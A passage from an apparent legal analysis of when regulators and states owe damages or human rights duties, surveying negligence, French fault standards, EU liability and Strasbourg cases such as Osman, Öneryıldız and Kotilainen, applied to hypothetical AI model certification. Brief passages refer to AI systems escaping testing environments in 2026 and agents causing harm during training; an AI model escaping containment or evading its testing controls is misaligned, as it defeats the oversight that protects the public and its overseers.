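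A serious-fault standard would suit an AI regulator that makes difficult technical judgments. A board that misjudged a new kind of danger after careful study would not have to pay, but one that approved a model without opening the test results probably would. The standard is less suitable for simple tasks, because a developer whose valid registration disappeared through one typing error might lose millions of pounds and be unable to show that the error was serious.

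### Canada and New Zealand

In *Cooper v Hobart* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada reached much the same result as the Privy Council. Eron Mortgage Corporation, a licensed broker in British Columbia, collapsed in 1997. It owed investors over $180 million more than it could pay, according to a *Cambridge Law Journal* note, *Negligence* (2002). Investors sued the official who registered and regulated mortgage brokers. Investment Executive's *Investors have no financial recourse against regulators* reports that they said he had known about Eron's problems for a year before he acted and should have warned them.

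The court unanimously held that the statute did not impose a duty of care on the registrar. His duty was to the public as a whole, and he had to balance investors' interests against the need for an efficient mortgage market. The judges added that even if he had a close enough relationship with investors, the claim would have failed for policy reasons. He had to make discretionary decisions, he could not control how many people invested or how much, and a duty would have made taxpayers insure private investments.

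An AI regulator would face the same problem of scale. Millions of people can use a single model, and intruders can use it against people who have never heard of it. A regulator could argue that nobody could predict the number of claims. That argument is weak against a developer whose entry the regulator deleted by mistake, because the regulator knows who that developer is.

In New Zealand's best-known case, kiwifruit growers claimed NZ$450 million after a bacterial disease called Psa3 began to destroy their vines in 2010. They said it had arrived in a consignment of pollen from China, which the Ministry of Agriculture and Forestry had allowed an importer to bring in. In 2018 the High Court held that the ministry owed a duty of care to growers with a property interest in the affected orchards and had breached it when granting the permit.

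The Court of Appeal of New Zealand reversed that decision in *Attorney-General v Strathboss Kiwifruit Ltd* (2020). It agreed that officials had been careless and that their failures had probably let the disease in, as Bell Gully's *Kiwifruit appeal allowed* (2020) explains. In particular, they had not effectively assessed the risk before granting the permit. But the court held that the state was immune and would have owed no duty anyway. Russell McVeagh's *Kiwifruit growers settle class action with the Crown* identifies the risk of indeterminate liability as an important reason.

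*Strathboss* is closer to AI certification than the banking cases are, because official approval let the danger into the country. If officials certified a model without a proper risk assessment, a victim could make much the same argument as the growers, and a court could accept every criticism of the officials and still dismiss the claim. The Supreme Court of New Zealand agreed to hear the growers' appeal, but the government settled before the hearing for NZ$40 million, about 9% of the claim, according to Shortland Chambers' *Government pays NZ$40m to settle kiwifruit claim*. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the ministry owed the growers a duty.

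### France: gross fault for banks, ordinary fault for medicines

French administrative courts are more willing to make the state pay damages. The victim must prove fault, loss and a direct link between them, but does not need to establish a duty of care as in English law. Ordinary fault (*faute simple*) is enough for most public services, while a few services that are difficult to carry out are liable only for gross fault (*faute lourde*).

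In *Kechichian* (2001), the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that the state is liable for poor bank supervision only if the supervisor committed gross fault. The claimants had lost deposits when a bank failed, and they blamed the Banking Commission, then the bank supervisor. A lower court had applied the ordinary fault standard. The Conseil d'État rejected that standard because of the nature of the commission's powers and because the state's liability for poor supervision must not replace a bank's own liability to its depositors. But it found that the commission had committed gross fault and ordered the state to pay part of the loss, so the standard is demanding but does not make the state immune.

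In November 2016, the Conseil d'État chose the ordinary standard for medicines regulation, under which the state is liable for any fault by the French medicines agency. The cases concerned Mediator, a diabetes drug that many doctors prescribed for weight loss. It could damage heart valves and cause high blood pressure in the lungs. The agency had enough evidence of these dangers by July 1999 to suspend or withdraw its approval, but the drug stayed on the market until late 2009. The Conseil d'État held that the agency's failure to act from 1999 was a fault.

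Its reason was the nature and purpose of the agency's powers. The agency decides whether each medicine may be on the market, and it does so to protect patients' health. A bank supervisor, by contrast, oversees a business that makes thousands of decisions a year, and depositors accept some financial risk. French judges also worry that an ordinary standard would turn the state into an insurer of failed banks.

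In the Mediator cases, the Conseil d'État allowed the state to invoke the manufacturer's deception of the agency to reduce the state's share of the damages. An AI regulator could use the same argument if a developer had falsified its test results.

A French court might well apply the medicines standard to a regulator that tests each model, decides whether the developer may release it and can withdraw approval. The banking standard would suit a regulator that only checks whether companies follow their own safety policies. But a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a drug, and judges might think assessing a model is difficult enough to justify a gross fault rule. Legislators could avoid this uncertainty by stating the standard in the law that creates the regulator.

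### Germany: whom does the duty protect?

In Germany, ordinary negligence is enough for liability, but the official must have breached a duty owed to the victim, not only to the general public. Under section 839 of the Civil Code, an official who intentionally or negligently breaches such a duty must compensate the victim. Article 34 of the constitution normally transfers this liability to the state.

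In 1979 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that bank supervisors could owe a duty to depositors. Parliament responded in 1984 with a law under which the supervisor acted only in the public interest. A similar rule now applies to BaFin, the national financial regulator. Depositors cannot recover under section 839 for careless supervision because, under the statute, the regulator's duty does not protect them individually.

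In Germany, a statutory clause saying that a regulator acts "only in the public interest" can end a lawsuit. If parliament put this clause in a law creating an AI certification office, victims of a badly certified model would have great difficulty suing. The clause would not necessarily stop a developer from suing over a wrongful refusal, since officials still owe duties to the company whose application they decide.

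Under Section 839, the state is liable for an official's mere negligence only when the victim cannot get compensation elsewhere, so someone injured by an AI model would generally have to pursue a solvent developer first. The state also owes nothing to a claimant who carelessly failed to challenge the official decision when a challenge would have prevented the loss. A developer would therefore have to contest an unlawful refusal promptly instead of waiting and claiming its lost profits.

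### The European Union: a sufficiently serious breach

The EU must compensate people for damage caused by its institutions under Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained the conditions in *Bergaderm* (2000). A French company made a sun oil containing a substance that scientists suspected of causing cancer. The European Commission restricted the substance, and the company blamed this measure for its financial ruin. It lost, but the court's test still applies:

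- The institution broke a rule intended to give rights to individuals.
- The breach was sufficiently serious.
- The breach directly caused the loss.

How serious the breach must be depends on how much discretion the institution had. If it had wide discretion, the breach is serious enough only if the institution "manifestly and gravely disregarded" the limits of that discretion. If it had little or none, merely breaking the rule may be enough. The Law Commission borrowed from this approach when it designed its serious fault test.

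The first condition is especially hard for victims of failed supervision to meet, as *Peter Paul* (2004) shows. Peter Paul and other depositors lost money when a German bank failed. They received up to 20,000 ecus (the forerunner of the euro) each because Germany had been late in introducing an EU deposit guarantee scheme. They then claimed the rest of their losses from the state for poor supervision, but under German law supervisors acted only in the public interest. The Court of Justice held that EU law permitted that rule. The banking directives required states to supervise banks, partly to protect depositors, but did not give depositors a right to effective supervision. The German courts dismissed the remaining claim in 2005.

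The EU is also unlikely to pay without fault. In *FIAMM* (2008), European makers of batteries and spectacle cases lost money when the United States put high duties on their goods in retaliation for EU banana import rules that broke world trade law. The Court of Justice held that EU law, as it then stood, did not make the EU liable for lawful legislation. It treated the banana rules as lawful within the EU because companies could not rely on world trade law in EU courts. Someone harmed by a model just below the AI Act's compute threshold would therefore need to show that the threshold was unlawful.

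### A notification that the Commission ignores

Suppose a developer notifies the European Commission in March, as the AI Act requires, that training its new model will take more than 10^25 operations. Nobody reads the notice, so the Commission does not add the model to its public list or ask any questions. In September, intruders use the model to shut down a hospital's computers in Lyon.

The hospital would have to sue the EU in the General Court in Luxembourg, normally within five years. It would first need to show that the AI Act gives it a right to proper supervision, and could cite the Act's aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission would answer that the banking directives also had protective aims, which did not help the depositors in *Peter Paul*. The hospital's best reply is that those directives coordinated the work of national supervisors, whereas the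 AI Act gives the Commission itself power over individual models. This difference may not persuade a court, because the Act never mentions compensation from the Commission.

The hospital has a better argument about seriousness. The Commission must keep its list up to date, and it has little discretion to leave off a model that clearly belongs there. It does have discretion over whether to investigate a model, since the Act mostly says what the Commission "may" do. But officials who never opened the notice cannot claim that they weighed the options and sensibly chose to wait.

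The claim would probably fail on causation anyway. The AI Act's duties to test the model and reduce systemic risks apply whether or not the model is on the list, so the hospital would have to prove that officials who read the notice would have examined the model, found the weakness and made the developer fix it before September. It would also have to explain why the intruders' crime did not break the link between the Commission's mistake and the loss.

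The hospital could not avoid these problems by suing France. The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so no French authority ignored the notice. The hospital could sue the French state in the French courts if a French authority had received a warning about a medical product built on the model and had a duty under the AI Act to act on it.

EU law sets similar minimum conditions for claims against member states. A state must pay if it breaks an EU rule intended to give the victim rights, the breach is sufficiently serious, and the breach directly causes the loss. *Peter Paul* would again make the first condition difficult to meet. But national law can be more generous. In France, the hospital could argue that ordinary fault is enough, as it is for medicines, so it might recover for a modest mistake by a regulator in Paris but not for a much worse one by a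 regulator in Brussels.

The table compares the main rules on damages, leaving aside human rights claims.

| Jurisdiction | Fault required | Main barrier | Leading case |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Ordinary negligence, or bad faith where the regulator has statutory immunity | Usually no duty to protect people from harm that the regulator did not create | *Tindall* (2024); *Three Rivers* (2001) for bad faith |
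| Canada | Ordinary negligence | The regulator's duty is usually to the public as a whole | *Cooper v Hobart* (2001) |
| New Zealand | Ordinary negligence | Immunity, and fear of indeterminate liability | *Strathboss* (2020) |
| France, bank supervision | Gross fault | Proving that the failure was grave enough | *Kechichian* (2001) |
| France, medicines regulation | Ordinary fault | Proving causation, and the manufacturer's share of the blame | Mediator decisions (2016) |
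| Germany | Intent or ordinary negligence | The duty must protect the claimant, which statute excludes for depositors | Federal Court of Justice in *Peter Paul* (2005) |
| EU institutions | A sufficiently serious breach | The rule must give the claimant rights | *Bergaderm* (2000) |
| Member states that break EU law | A sufficiently serious breach, unless national law is more generous | Rules on supervision may give victims no rights | Court of Justice in *Peter Paul* (2004) |

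## What must a state do to prevent harm under human rights law?

A victim who cannot sue a regulator for negligence may still have a claim under human rights law. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states to take life unlawfully and requires them to protect it, even when the danger comes from a private company or a criminal. Lawyers call this second duty a "positive obligation". In *Michael*, the case about the mishandled emergency call, the UK Supreme Court rejected the family's negligence claim but let their Article 2 claim go to trial.

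The state must make reasonable efforts to prevent harm, but it does not have to succeed. Victims therefore have to show that the authorities did less than they reasonably could have, but they do not have to meet the requirements of national negligence law. They normally go to the national courts first and can then complain to the European Court of Human Rights, which can order the state to compensate them. The convention binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. It does not bind the United States, where *DeShaney* rules out most similar claims.

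### Two duties to protect life

States have a general duty to regulate threats to life. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) that the rules on a dangerous activity must cover its licensing, operation, security and supervision, and must require those who carry it out to take practical steps to protect the public. The rules must also work in practice, so a state can breach this duty by failing to enforce a good law.

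It is unclear whether the court would treat training a frontier AI model as a dangerous activity. It has applied that label to firearms and rubbish tips, but in 2019 it left open whether driving a car qualifies. If frontier training qualified, a state whose only safeguard was a list of developers' names and addresses might have trouble showing that it supervised those developers.

States must also act when they know that particular people are in danger. The leading case is *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher became obsessed with a pupil, and in 1988 he shot the boy and killed the boy's father. The family said the police had received plenty of warnings. The court held that if the police know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to someone's life, they must take every reasonable step to prevent the death. The family lost because the police never had enough information to recognise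 such a risk.

The court added in *Osman* that not every claimed risk to life obliges the authorities to act. Police have to choose priorities and cannot predict what everyone will do, and the court did not want to place an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on them.

The family did win their complaint that they had been denied access to a court. The English courts had dismissed their negligence claim under a rule that protected the police, and the European Court of Human Rights found that this automatic immunity violated their right to a hearing, according to the Global Health and Human Rights Database's *Osman v. United Kingdom*. The European Court largely withdrew this criticism in 2001, when it accepted that English judges had only been deciding how far the duty of care extended. States can therefore limit negligence claims against regulators. But the European Court has also said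 that compensation should in principle be available when a state violates the right to life, so an immunity that left a bereaved family with no way to obtain compensation would be hard to defend.

### Warnings about a rubbish tip and a mudslide

In May 1991, experts appointed by a Turkish court warned that a rubbish tip in Istanbul had no means of preventing a methane explosion. The nearest slum dwellings stood about 50 metres away. By the end of June, four local councils, the governor and the Prime Minister's Environment Office all knew about the report. The Environment Office asked for improvements, but the city council opposed them, and three of the councils tried to have the report set aside. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded. Refuse buried about ten homes and killed 39 people, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız.

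The Strasbourg court found that the authorities knew or should have known of a real and immediate risk. The explosion came almost two years after the warning, so a risk can be "immediate" long before it causes harm. Officials did not need to know who would die, because the danger to people living near the tip was obvious. The court thought the duty to act was stronger because the authorities had set up the tip and authorised its operation. Someone harmed by a certified AI model could use only the point about authorisation, since the regulator would have authorised the model but not built it.

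Turkey replied that it had limited money and that the victims had built their homes illegally. The court agreed that judges should not choose a city's policies, but it found that a gas-extraction system would have been effective without costing too much. It rejected the argument about illegal building because officials had left the residents undisturbed for years, taxed them and charged them for public services.

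*Budayeva v. Russia* (2008) shows how far a state can rely on its freedom to choose between safety measures, which the court calls its margin of appreciation. In 1999 a mudslide damaged the dam that protected the town of Tyrnauz in the Caucasus. Officials received four warnings over the next year. A research institute told them to repair the dam or at least set up observation posts in the mountains to give residents time to escape. The officials did neither, and mudslides killed eight people in July 2000.

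Russia, which was then bound by the convention, said that nobody could have predicted such a powerful mudslide. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that states have a wide choice of measures, especially against natural disasters, and asked what else Russia had done to protect the town. It found that the authorities had "ended up by taking no measures at all" and that Russia had violated Article 2.

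The residents lost their separate claim for their flats and belongings. The court doubted that a repaired dam would have saved the buildings, and Russia had already given the residents free housing and about €530 each. The court also held that states must do less to protect property from natural hazards than from man-made ones. In the Istanbul tip case, however, it had found that Turkey's gross negligence violated Öneryıldız's right to property as well as his relatives' right to life. Because AI is man-made, this distinction would help victims of a cyberattack that destroyed property without killing anyone, though they might also need to prove gross negligence.

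### A gun licence in Finland

In both cases, officials ignored clear warnings for many months. A later case from Finland is more demanding of states, because the police responded to a warning within hours and had no reason to expect a killing.

In June 2008 a 22-year-old student in Kauhajoki applied for a licence to buy a gun for target shooting. He falsely told the police that he had practised with his father's gun. A Detective Chief Inspector interviewed him and granted the licence in August. The police did not know that he was taking medication for severe depression and panic attacks, or that he had planned a school shooting in 2002, although police in another part of the country had heard about the plan.

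On Friday 19 September, a member of the public found online videos of the student firing his gun at a shooting range. The student had also posted texts in English about war and dying, and had joined an online group named after the massacre at Columbine High School. Several officers suspected that he might attack a school. The inspector was off duty. His replacement gave them permission to seize the gun temporarily, but the student had gone away for the weekend.

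On Monday the inspector watched the videos, called the student in and talked with him for about 15 minutes. The student explained that the texts were song lyrics, and the inspector gave him a verbal warning and let him keep the gun. The next morning the student killed nine other students and a teacher at his college, and then himself.

A Finnish appeal court convicted the inspector of negligently breaching his official duty. The law allowed police to seize a gun temporarily as a precaution if its holder had behaved disturbingly, even without suspecting a crime. The court held that the inspector had no discretion to leave the gun with the student. But it found that he could not have foreseen the killings and that his negligence had not caused them, so the state owed the families nothing.

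The families complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected much of their case in *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020). The court found that Finland's gun laws were adequate, that the police had followed them when they granted the licence, and that officers could not routinely read people's medical records. The lack of a national system for sharing information about old threats was not a violation either. Since the student's posts contained no threats, the police neither knew nor should have known of a real and immediate risk, so the duty in *Osman* did not arise.

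The court nevertheless held, by six votes to one, that Finland had violated Article 2 (press release, *Finnish authorities failed to take the precautionary measure of seizing a student's weapon*, 2020). It reasoned that because guns are so dangerous, the authorities that license them owe the public a special duty of diligence. They must intervene when they learn of facts that raise "concrete suspicions" about whether a licence holder still meets the requirements. The posts were enough to trigger this duty because they cast doubt on whether the student could safely keep a gun.

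The court then considered what the police could have done. They had the power to seize the gun and had nearly done so. Finnish law set a low threshold for seizure, and losing the gun for a while would not have seriously affected the student's rights. It was enough that a reasonable measure could have had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm", and the families did not have to prove that taking the gun would have saved anyone. In an ordinary negligence claim, by contrast, victims usually have to show that they would have escaped the harm if the official had taken care.

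The court ordered Finland to pay €30,000 to each of ten households, and another €31,572 to one victim's son for the loss of his mother's financial support. These sums are small for a death, which suggests that a state would usually pay far less under Article 2 than under a national system that compensates victims in full.

After the shooting, Finland made it harder to get a gun. According to the extracts from Finnish law in *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland*, since June 2011 officials have been able to obtain an applicant's health records when they need them to assess suitability. Applicants for a handgun licence must generally be at least 20, and many must show two years of active practice.

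### Was the Finnish ruling fair to officials?

Judge Tim Eicke, who dissented, thought the majority had used hindsight to invent a new duty. In the earlier cases about protecting the general public, the state had, for example, released a dangerous prisoner or given a gun to an unsuitable police officer. The student had never been in the state's charge, and the police had assessed him properly before they licensed him. Eicke warned that the ruling put licensing authorities in "a true lose-lose situation". If they waited, the state might have to pay for a death, but if they acted, a harmless licence holder might be unable to prove that he was harmless.

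Eicke also pointed out an inconsistency. The majority accepted the Finnish court's view that the failure to seize the gun had not caused the killings, but still awarded the son compensation for the loss of his mother's support.

His criticism has some force, because the majority did not explain its standard very clearly. It repeated that one official's error of judgment is not enough to violate Article 2, then said that the inspector's failure went beyond such an error. The best explanation is that Finnish law had already settled what the inspector should do. He had an easy, temporary safeguard, his colleagues had obtained permission to use it, and a Finnish court had found that he had to use it. If so, officials who make a difficult prediction and get it wrong have less to fear from the ruling than Eicke thought.

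### Suspending a certified model

*Kotilainen* is especially relevant to a regulator that can certify AI models and suspend their certificates. Suppose a European regulator certifies a model that has passed every required test. Three months later, a researcher sends the regulator evidence that the model will help intruders take over hospital computers. An official speaks briefly with the developer by phone, accepts its assurances, and closes the file. Intruders then use the model to shut down a hospital, and a patient dies.

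The original certificate would probably not violate Article 2, because the rules were adequate and officials followed them. The patient's family would have a better case about the phone call. The researcher's evidence raised a concrete suspicion that the model no longer met the standard, so the family could rely on the special duty of diligence without proving that officials knew which hospital was in danger. They would have to show that suspending the certificate had a real prospect of preventing or reducing the harm, which could still be difficult if the intruders had their own copy of the model.

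The regulator would have two good replies. First, any misuse of a gun can kill, whereas AI models have many harmless uses, so a court might decide that the special duty does not cover AI models. Second, suspending a popular model could disrupt thousands of businesses, including other hospitals, whereas taking one student's gun hurts almost nobody. The regulator would find it harder to justify not taking a smaller step, such as ordering the developer to block the dangerous feature while officials investigated.

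A regulator that only keeps a registry may have no power to suspend a model. The *Osman* test covers only measures within the authorities' powers, so officials at such a registry would not be at fault for leaving the model in use. The family could argue instead that the legislature should have given someone that power, since Article 2 binds the whole state. That argument relies on the general duty to regulate, which leaves states a wide choice of measures.

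A regulator's failure to detect a training run would be the hardest kind of failure to challenge. If a company hid its run, the family would have to show that the regulator ought to have known about it. The court does not expect authorities to discover everything, and it did not blame the police in Kauhajoki for missing information that another police department already had.

### Climate change and missing targets

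The danger in the Finnish case came from a single gunman. The KlimaSeniorinnen case concerned climate change, to which Switzerland was only one of many contributors. KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, and four individual women complained that the government was doing too little to prevent heatwaves, which are especially dangerous for older people.

In April 2024 the Strasbourg court found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life under Article 8 of the convention and the right to a court under Article 6. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, no international court had previously ruled against a state on human rights grounds for doing too little about climate change. Switzerland had missed earlier emissions targets and had not set a carbon budget or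 an equivalent national limit. The court gave states little freedom over whether to set adequate targets but a wide choice of ways to meet them.

Switzerland could not avoid responsibility by pointing out that its emissions were too small to cause a heatwave. The court again asked whether reasonable measures would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm. A state therefore could not justify having no AI rules just by pointing out that most frontier developers were based elsewhere.

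The comparison with AI is limited, however. The judges could rely on decades of climate science and on targets that governments had accepted under the Paris Agreement. Governments have no comparable agreement on how much risk from AI is acceptable or how to measure it.

### States that authorise private risk

International courts apply a similar standard outside human rights law when a state authorises a private company to do something risky. Under the law of the sea, a company can mine the deep seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it. Nauru, a small Pacific island state, had sponsored one company and feared it could not afford to pay for a serious accident. At Nauru's suggestion, the International Seabed Authority asked for a legal opinion on the responsibilities of sponsoring states.

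A sponsoring state has to "ensure" that the company follows the rules. In a February 2011 opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea interpreted this as a duty of due diligence, although "ensure" sounds like a duty of result. The state must pass suitable laws, supervise the company and enforce the rules, but it does not guarantee that the company will obey. More dangerous activities require more care, and the standard can rise as scientists learn more.

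The chamber rejected strict liability. A sponsoring state has to pay only if it breached its own duties and that breach caused the damage. The judges recognised that this leaves a gap, since a careful state would owe nothing even if the company could not pay for all the damage. They suggested that the Seabed Authority consider a trust fund to cover such losses. They also declined to set a generally lower standard for developing countries, because companies might then seek out the sponsors with the weakest rules.

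Seabed mining is a close parallel to a certified training run, because a private operator needs official approval before starting work whose dangers nobody fully understands. The parallel suggests that a regulator who approves a run does not automatically become liable if the run causes harm.

The International Court of Justice took a similar view in its climate opinion of July 2025. It found that, besides the treaty duties described earlier, states have a duty under customary international law to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state can break this duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions, or by licensing companies to look for fossil fuels. The wrongful act is the state's failure to take care, not the emissions. The state owes compensation only if there is a sufficiently direct and certain link between its breach and the damage.

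Neither opinion is binding, though both carry great weight. They concern the environment, so a court would have to decide whether the same reasoning applies to an AI model that someone uses to attack a hospital abroad.

### Must states regulate AI?

The convention does not directly bind ordinary companies, so people harmed by an AI business have to bring their human rights claims against the state. The Council of Europe has applied the case law to AI in a handbook, where the chapter *Positive obligations under the ECHR and the ESC* says that states must protect people through effective regulation and oversight "throughout the AI lifecycle", a phrase broad enough to include training. The Council expects states to have a wide choice of measures, but much less choice when AI systems pose serious risks to human rights. The chapter supports these points with cases on subjects such as pollution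 and hospitals. The handbook does not bind judges, but a claimant could cite it as evidence that governments knew what the convention might require.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further and argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when waiting could lead to irreversible harm. They regard this as a general principle of international law, which would bind states even without a treaty. Combining it with states' duty to protect life, they conclude that states must regulate AI now.

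Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists disagree about the probability of extinction, and rely on general agreement that it is not zero. That is a very easy test to meet, since many remote dangers also have a probability above zero. They can reply that the size of the loss matters too, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives. But the Strasbourg court does not usually calculate expected losses. A disputed chance of extinction would probably not count as a real and immediate risk under *Osman*, although it could still be relevant to the general duty to regulate, which depends partly on how many lives are at stake.

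The events of 2026 strengthen the argument, because governments can no longer claim that nobody warned them. In September, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, warned that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, and said that an AI that escapes its testing environment is too powerful, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). But the AI escapes from testing environments are much better evidence that AI can carry out cyberattacks than that it could end humanity. A claimant would do better to rely on the danger of cyberattacks on hospitals or power stations, which is easier to prove and serious enough to require regulation.

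The status of the precautionary principle in customary law is also disputed. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel declined to decide the question. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber noted a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, which implies that it was not yet clearly established. But the chamber also held that due diligence requires states to act on plausible signs of danger even when the scientific evidence is incomplete. Druzin and colleagues may therefore not need a separate principle, because a state that ignored such signs would already have failed to take reasonable care.

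In a draft completed in April 2024, Druzin and colleagues criticised existing rules for covering only narrower risks, such as consumer safety and privacy. The EU, California and New York have since introduced duties aimed at catastrophic or systemic risks. A claimant there would have to show that these laws are inadequate, which is much harder than showing that a state has done nothing. Under Druzin and colleagues' argument, a state could use audits or licences instead of a registry of training runs. It would also not be liable if it designed a sensible scheme, ran it carefully and still failed to prevent a disaster.

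### Who could bring the claim, and against whom?

The European Convention generally protects only people within a state's jurisdiction, which usually means its territory. On the day of the Swiss climate ruling, the Strasbourg court rejected a complaint by six young people from Portugal against 32 other countries. The court held that being affected by those countries' emissions did not bring the six within their jurisdiction. By the same reasoning, if a French regulator carelessly certified a model and someone used it to kill a patient in Kenya, the patient's family would probably have no claim against France in Strasbourg.

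The hospital patients in Lyon are within French jurisdiction, but they would have a different problem because the European Commission ignored the notice in that example, and the EU is not a party to the convention.

Many frontier developers are American. In 1992, the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that also protects the right to life. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interprets it as requiring states to regulate companies based in their territory when the companies' activities directly affect the lives of people abroad in a reasonably foreseeable way. That interpretation would help the family in Kenya, but the United States rejects it and has not agreed to let individuals complain to the committee. Another state could bring a complaint, though the committee cannot impose sanctions.

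Human rights courts also limit who can complain. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights dismissed four women's individual complaints because they did not meet the "especially high threshold" for showing that climate change personally affected them. It let the association's complaint proceed, but under rules developed specifically for climate change, and it confirmed that nobody may sue simply on behalf of the public. A parent whose child died because of a misused AI model would easily qualify as a victim, but someone who feared that the next training run might cause a catastrophe probably would not. An association would first have to persuade the court to extend its climate rules to AI.

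Some states also let recognised organisations bring collective complaints, without naming a victim, under the European Social Charter, a separate treaty on social and economic rights. In a case about pollution from coal mining in Greece, the committee that hears these complaints decided that a state can be responsible for failing as a regulator even if it does not run the business, as the Council of Europe notes. An organisation could use this procedure to challenge weak AI oversight before anyone is hurt, but the committee's decisions do not give victims an enforceable right to damages.

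## What procedures must a regulator follow, and who can enforce them?

Courts also examine how officials reach their decisions. A regulator may have to study the risks before approving a training run, consult the public, give reasons, warn people in danger and investigate deaths. A claimant can sometimes enforce these procedural obligations before anybody is hurt and without proving that the model is dangerous.

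### Studies and consultation before approval

The leading European case on a government's duty to carry out studies is *Hatton and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003). In 1993 the British government introduced a new quota system for night flights at Heathrow Airport, and residents complained that it violated their right to respect for their private lives and homes under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights left ministers a wide choice over how much noise to allow, but held that a government deciding such complex questions must first carry out appropriate investigations and studies.

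The studies do not have to cover everything. The residents pointed out that nobody had researched before 1993 whether aircraft noise stopped people from falling asleep. The court still found no violation of Article 8, by twelve votes to five. The government had studied how often aircraft woke people and had published its plans for comment. Each scheme also lasted at most five years, so the next one could take account of new research. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator could approve a training run despite gaps in the science, though it would probably have to review its rules much more often than every five years.

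The European Court of Human Rights described the duty more fully in *Taşkın and Others v. Turkey* (2004), which concerned a gold mine that used cyanide. Authorities must study the dangers in advance and give the public access to the conclusions. People affected must also be able to appeal to a court if they think officials gave their interests too little weight. Turkey had carried out studies and held a public meeting, but it lost because the government let the mine operate after Turkey's highest administrative court had annulled the permit. The European Court awarded each claimant €3,000 without finding that any cyanide had leaked.

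Officials must also do this work early enough for it to affect the decision. In *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights considered ten licences for oil exploration in the Barents Sea. It held that a state must assess the effects on the climate before authorising a potentially dangerous activity, and must consult the public while all options are still open. Norway had not assessed the emissions from burning the oil abroad. The court found no violation because companies needed a separate approval before extracting oil, and the government had promised a full assessment at that stage.

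A regulator that certifies AI models in stages could use the same argument. It might authorise training after a limited study and postpone a fuller one until the developer asked to release the model. But most of the emissions in the Norwegian case would come after extraction, whereas an AI agent can cause harm during training, as the incidents of 2026 showed. The regulator would therefore need to study the security of the training environment before the run began.

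Public consultation on a single run would be difficult because the developer's plans contain trade secrets and security details. The regulator could instead consult the public on its general standards and publish a short summary of its findings on each run. These cases all concern the environment, so a court would have to extend them to AI. The Council of Europe supports that extension in its AI handbook, which applies the duty of risk assessment to official decisions about businesses, such as granting a licence.

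### Reasons for the decision

EU institutions must state the reasons for their legal acts, and American federal agencies must generally give at least a brief explanation when they refuse an application. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but judges often require them as a matter of fairness. A developer whose refusal letter said only "inadequate safeguards" would not know which safeguard to fix or whether it had grounds to sue.

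An agency's stated reasons also help a court review its decision. American judges normally assess the decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot defend it with new ones during the lawsuit.

Regulators have less incentive to explain an approval than a refusal, since the developer has no cause to complain. But without published reasons, a hospital or researcher would struggle to find out whether officials had considered a particular danger.

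### Warnings to people at risk

Between 1965 and 1990, divers worked for companies drilling for oil off Norway. Divers who return to normal pressure too quickly can get decompression sickness, so the companies used tables that set a safe speed. The companies kept these tables secret from competitors, and faster tables saved them money. In 1984 Norway's Petroleum Directorate found that, for a dive to 1,000 feet, the slowest table took almost a week longer than the fastest. The Directorate told a medical committee that it was worried, but it does not seem to have told the divers.

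Several divers who became disabled brought a case against Norway at the European Court of Human Rights. In *Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013), the court unanimously rejected their general complaints about safety rules and inspections. But it held by five votes to two that Norway had violated Article 8 by failing to ensure that the divers received essential information about decompression tables. Each diver received €8,000 but nothing for lost earnings, because the court could not tell what would have happened if the authorities had informed them.

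Strasbourg Observers (2014), a blog about the court, explains that the judgment extended the law in three ways. A state may have to provide information that nobody has asked for, the duty covers risks at work, and scientific uncertainty does not excuse a failure to provide information.

If an AI regulator learned that a model could break into a particular brand of hospital software, the developer's wish for secrecy would be a weak excuse under *Vilnes* for not telling the hospitals that use that software. A public announcement might help intruders, so the regulator could warn the hospitals privately and tell them how to protect themselves. The duty would be less clear if the model threatened computers in general, because the divers in *Vilnes* were a small group whose work the authorities had to approve.

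Section 1422 of New York's law, as Public.Law sets it out, does not require the state's AI office to warn anyone at risk. The office must omit from its annual report any information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

### Investigations after a death

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires an investigation when someone dies and the state may have failed to protect them. The duty can apply whether the state or a private party killed the person, as *Strasbourg's U-Turn on Independence as Part of an Effective Investigation* (2015) notes. The investigation must be independent, adequate and prompt. *Obligation to Investigate under Article 2 ECHR* adds that the state has some discretion over how to run it but must allow some public scrutiny.

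Courts call this a duty of means because the state must investigate but does not have to solve the case, which may be beyond its power. If intruders abroad shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the police may work hard and still never identify them. That failure alone does not violate Article 2. The state would violate it if nobody opened an investigation, or if officials waited until the companies involved had deleted their records.

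An investigation should also help prevent further deaths. The English Court of Appeal, in a case about disturbances at an immigration detention centre, quoted an earlier explanation that lessons from one death "may save the lives of others". For an AI incident, this means finding out whether officials received warnings and what they did about them. The regulator should not lead that part of the investigation, since it would be judging its own work.

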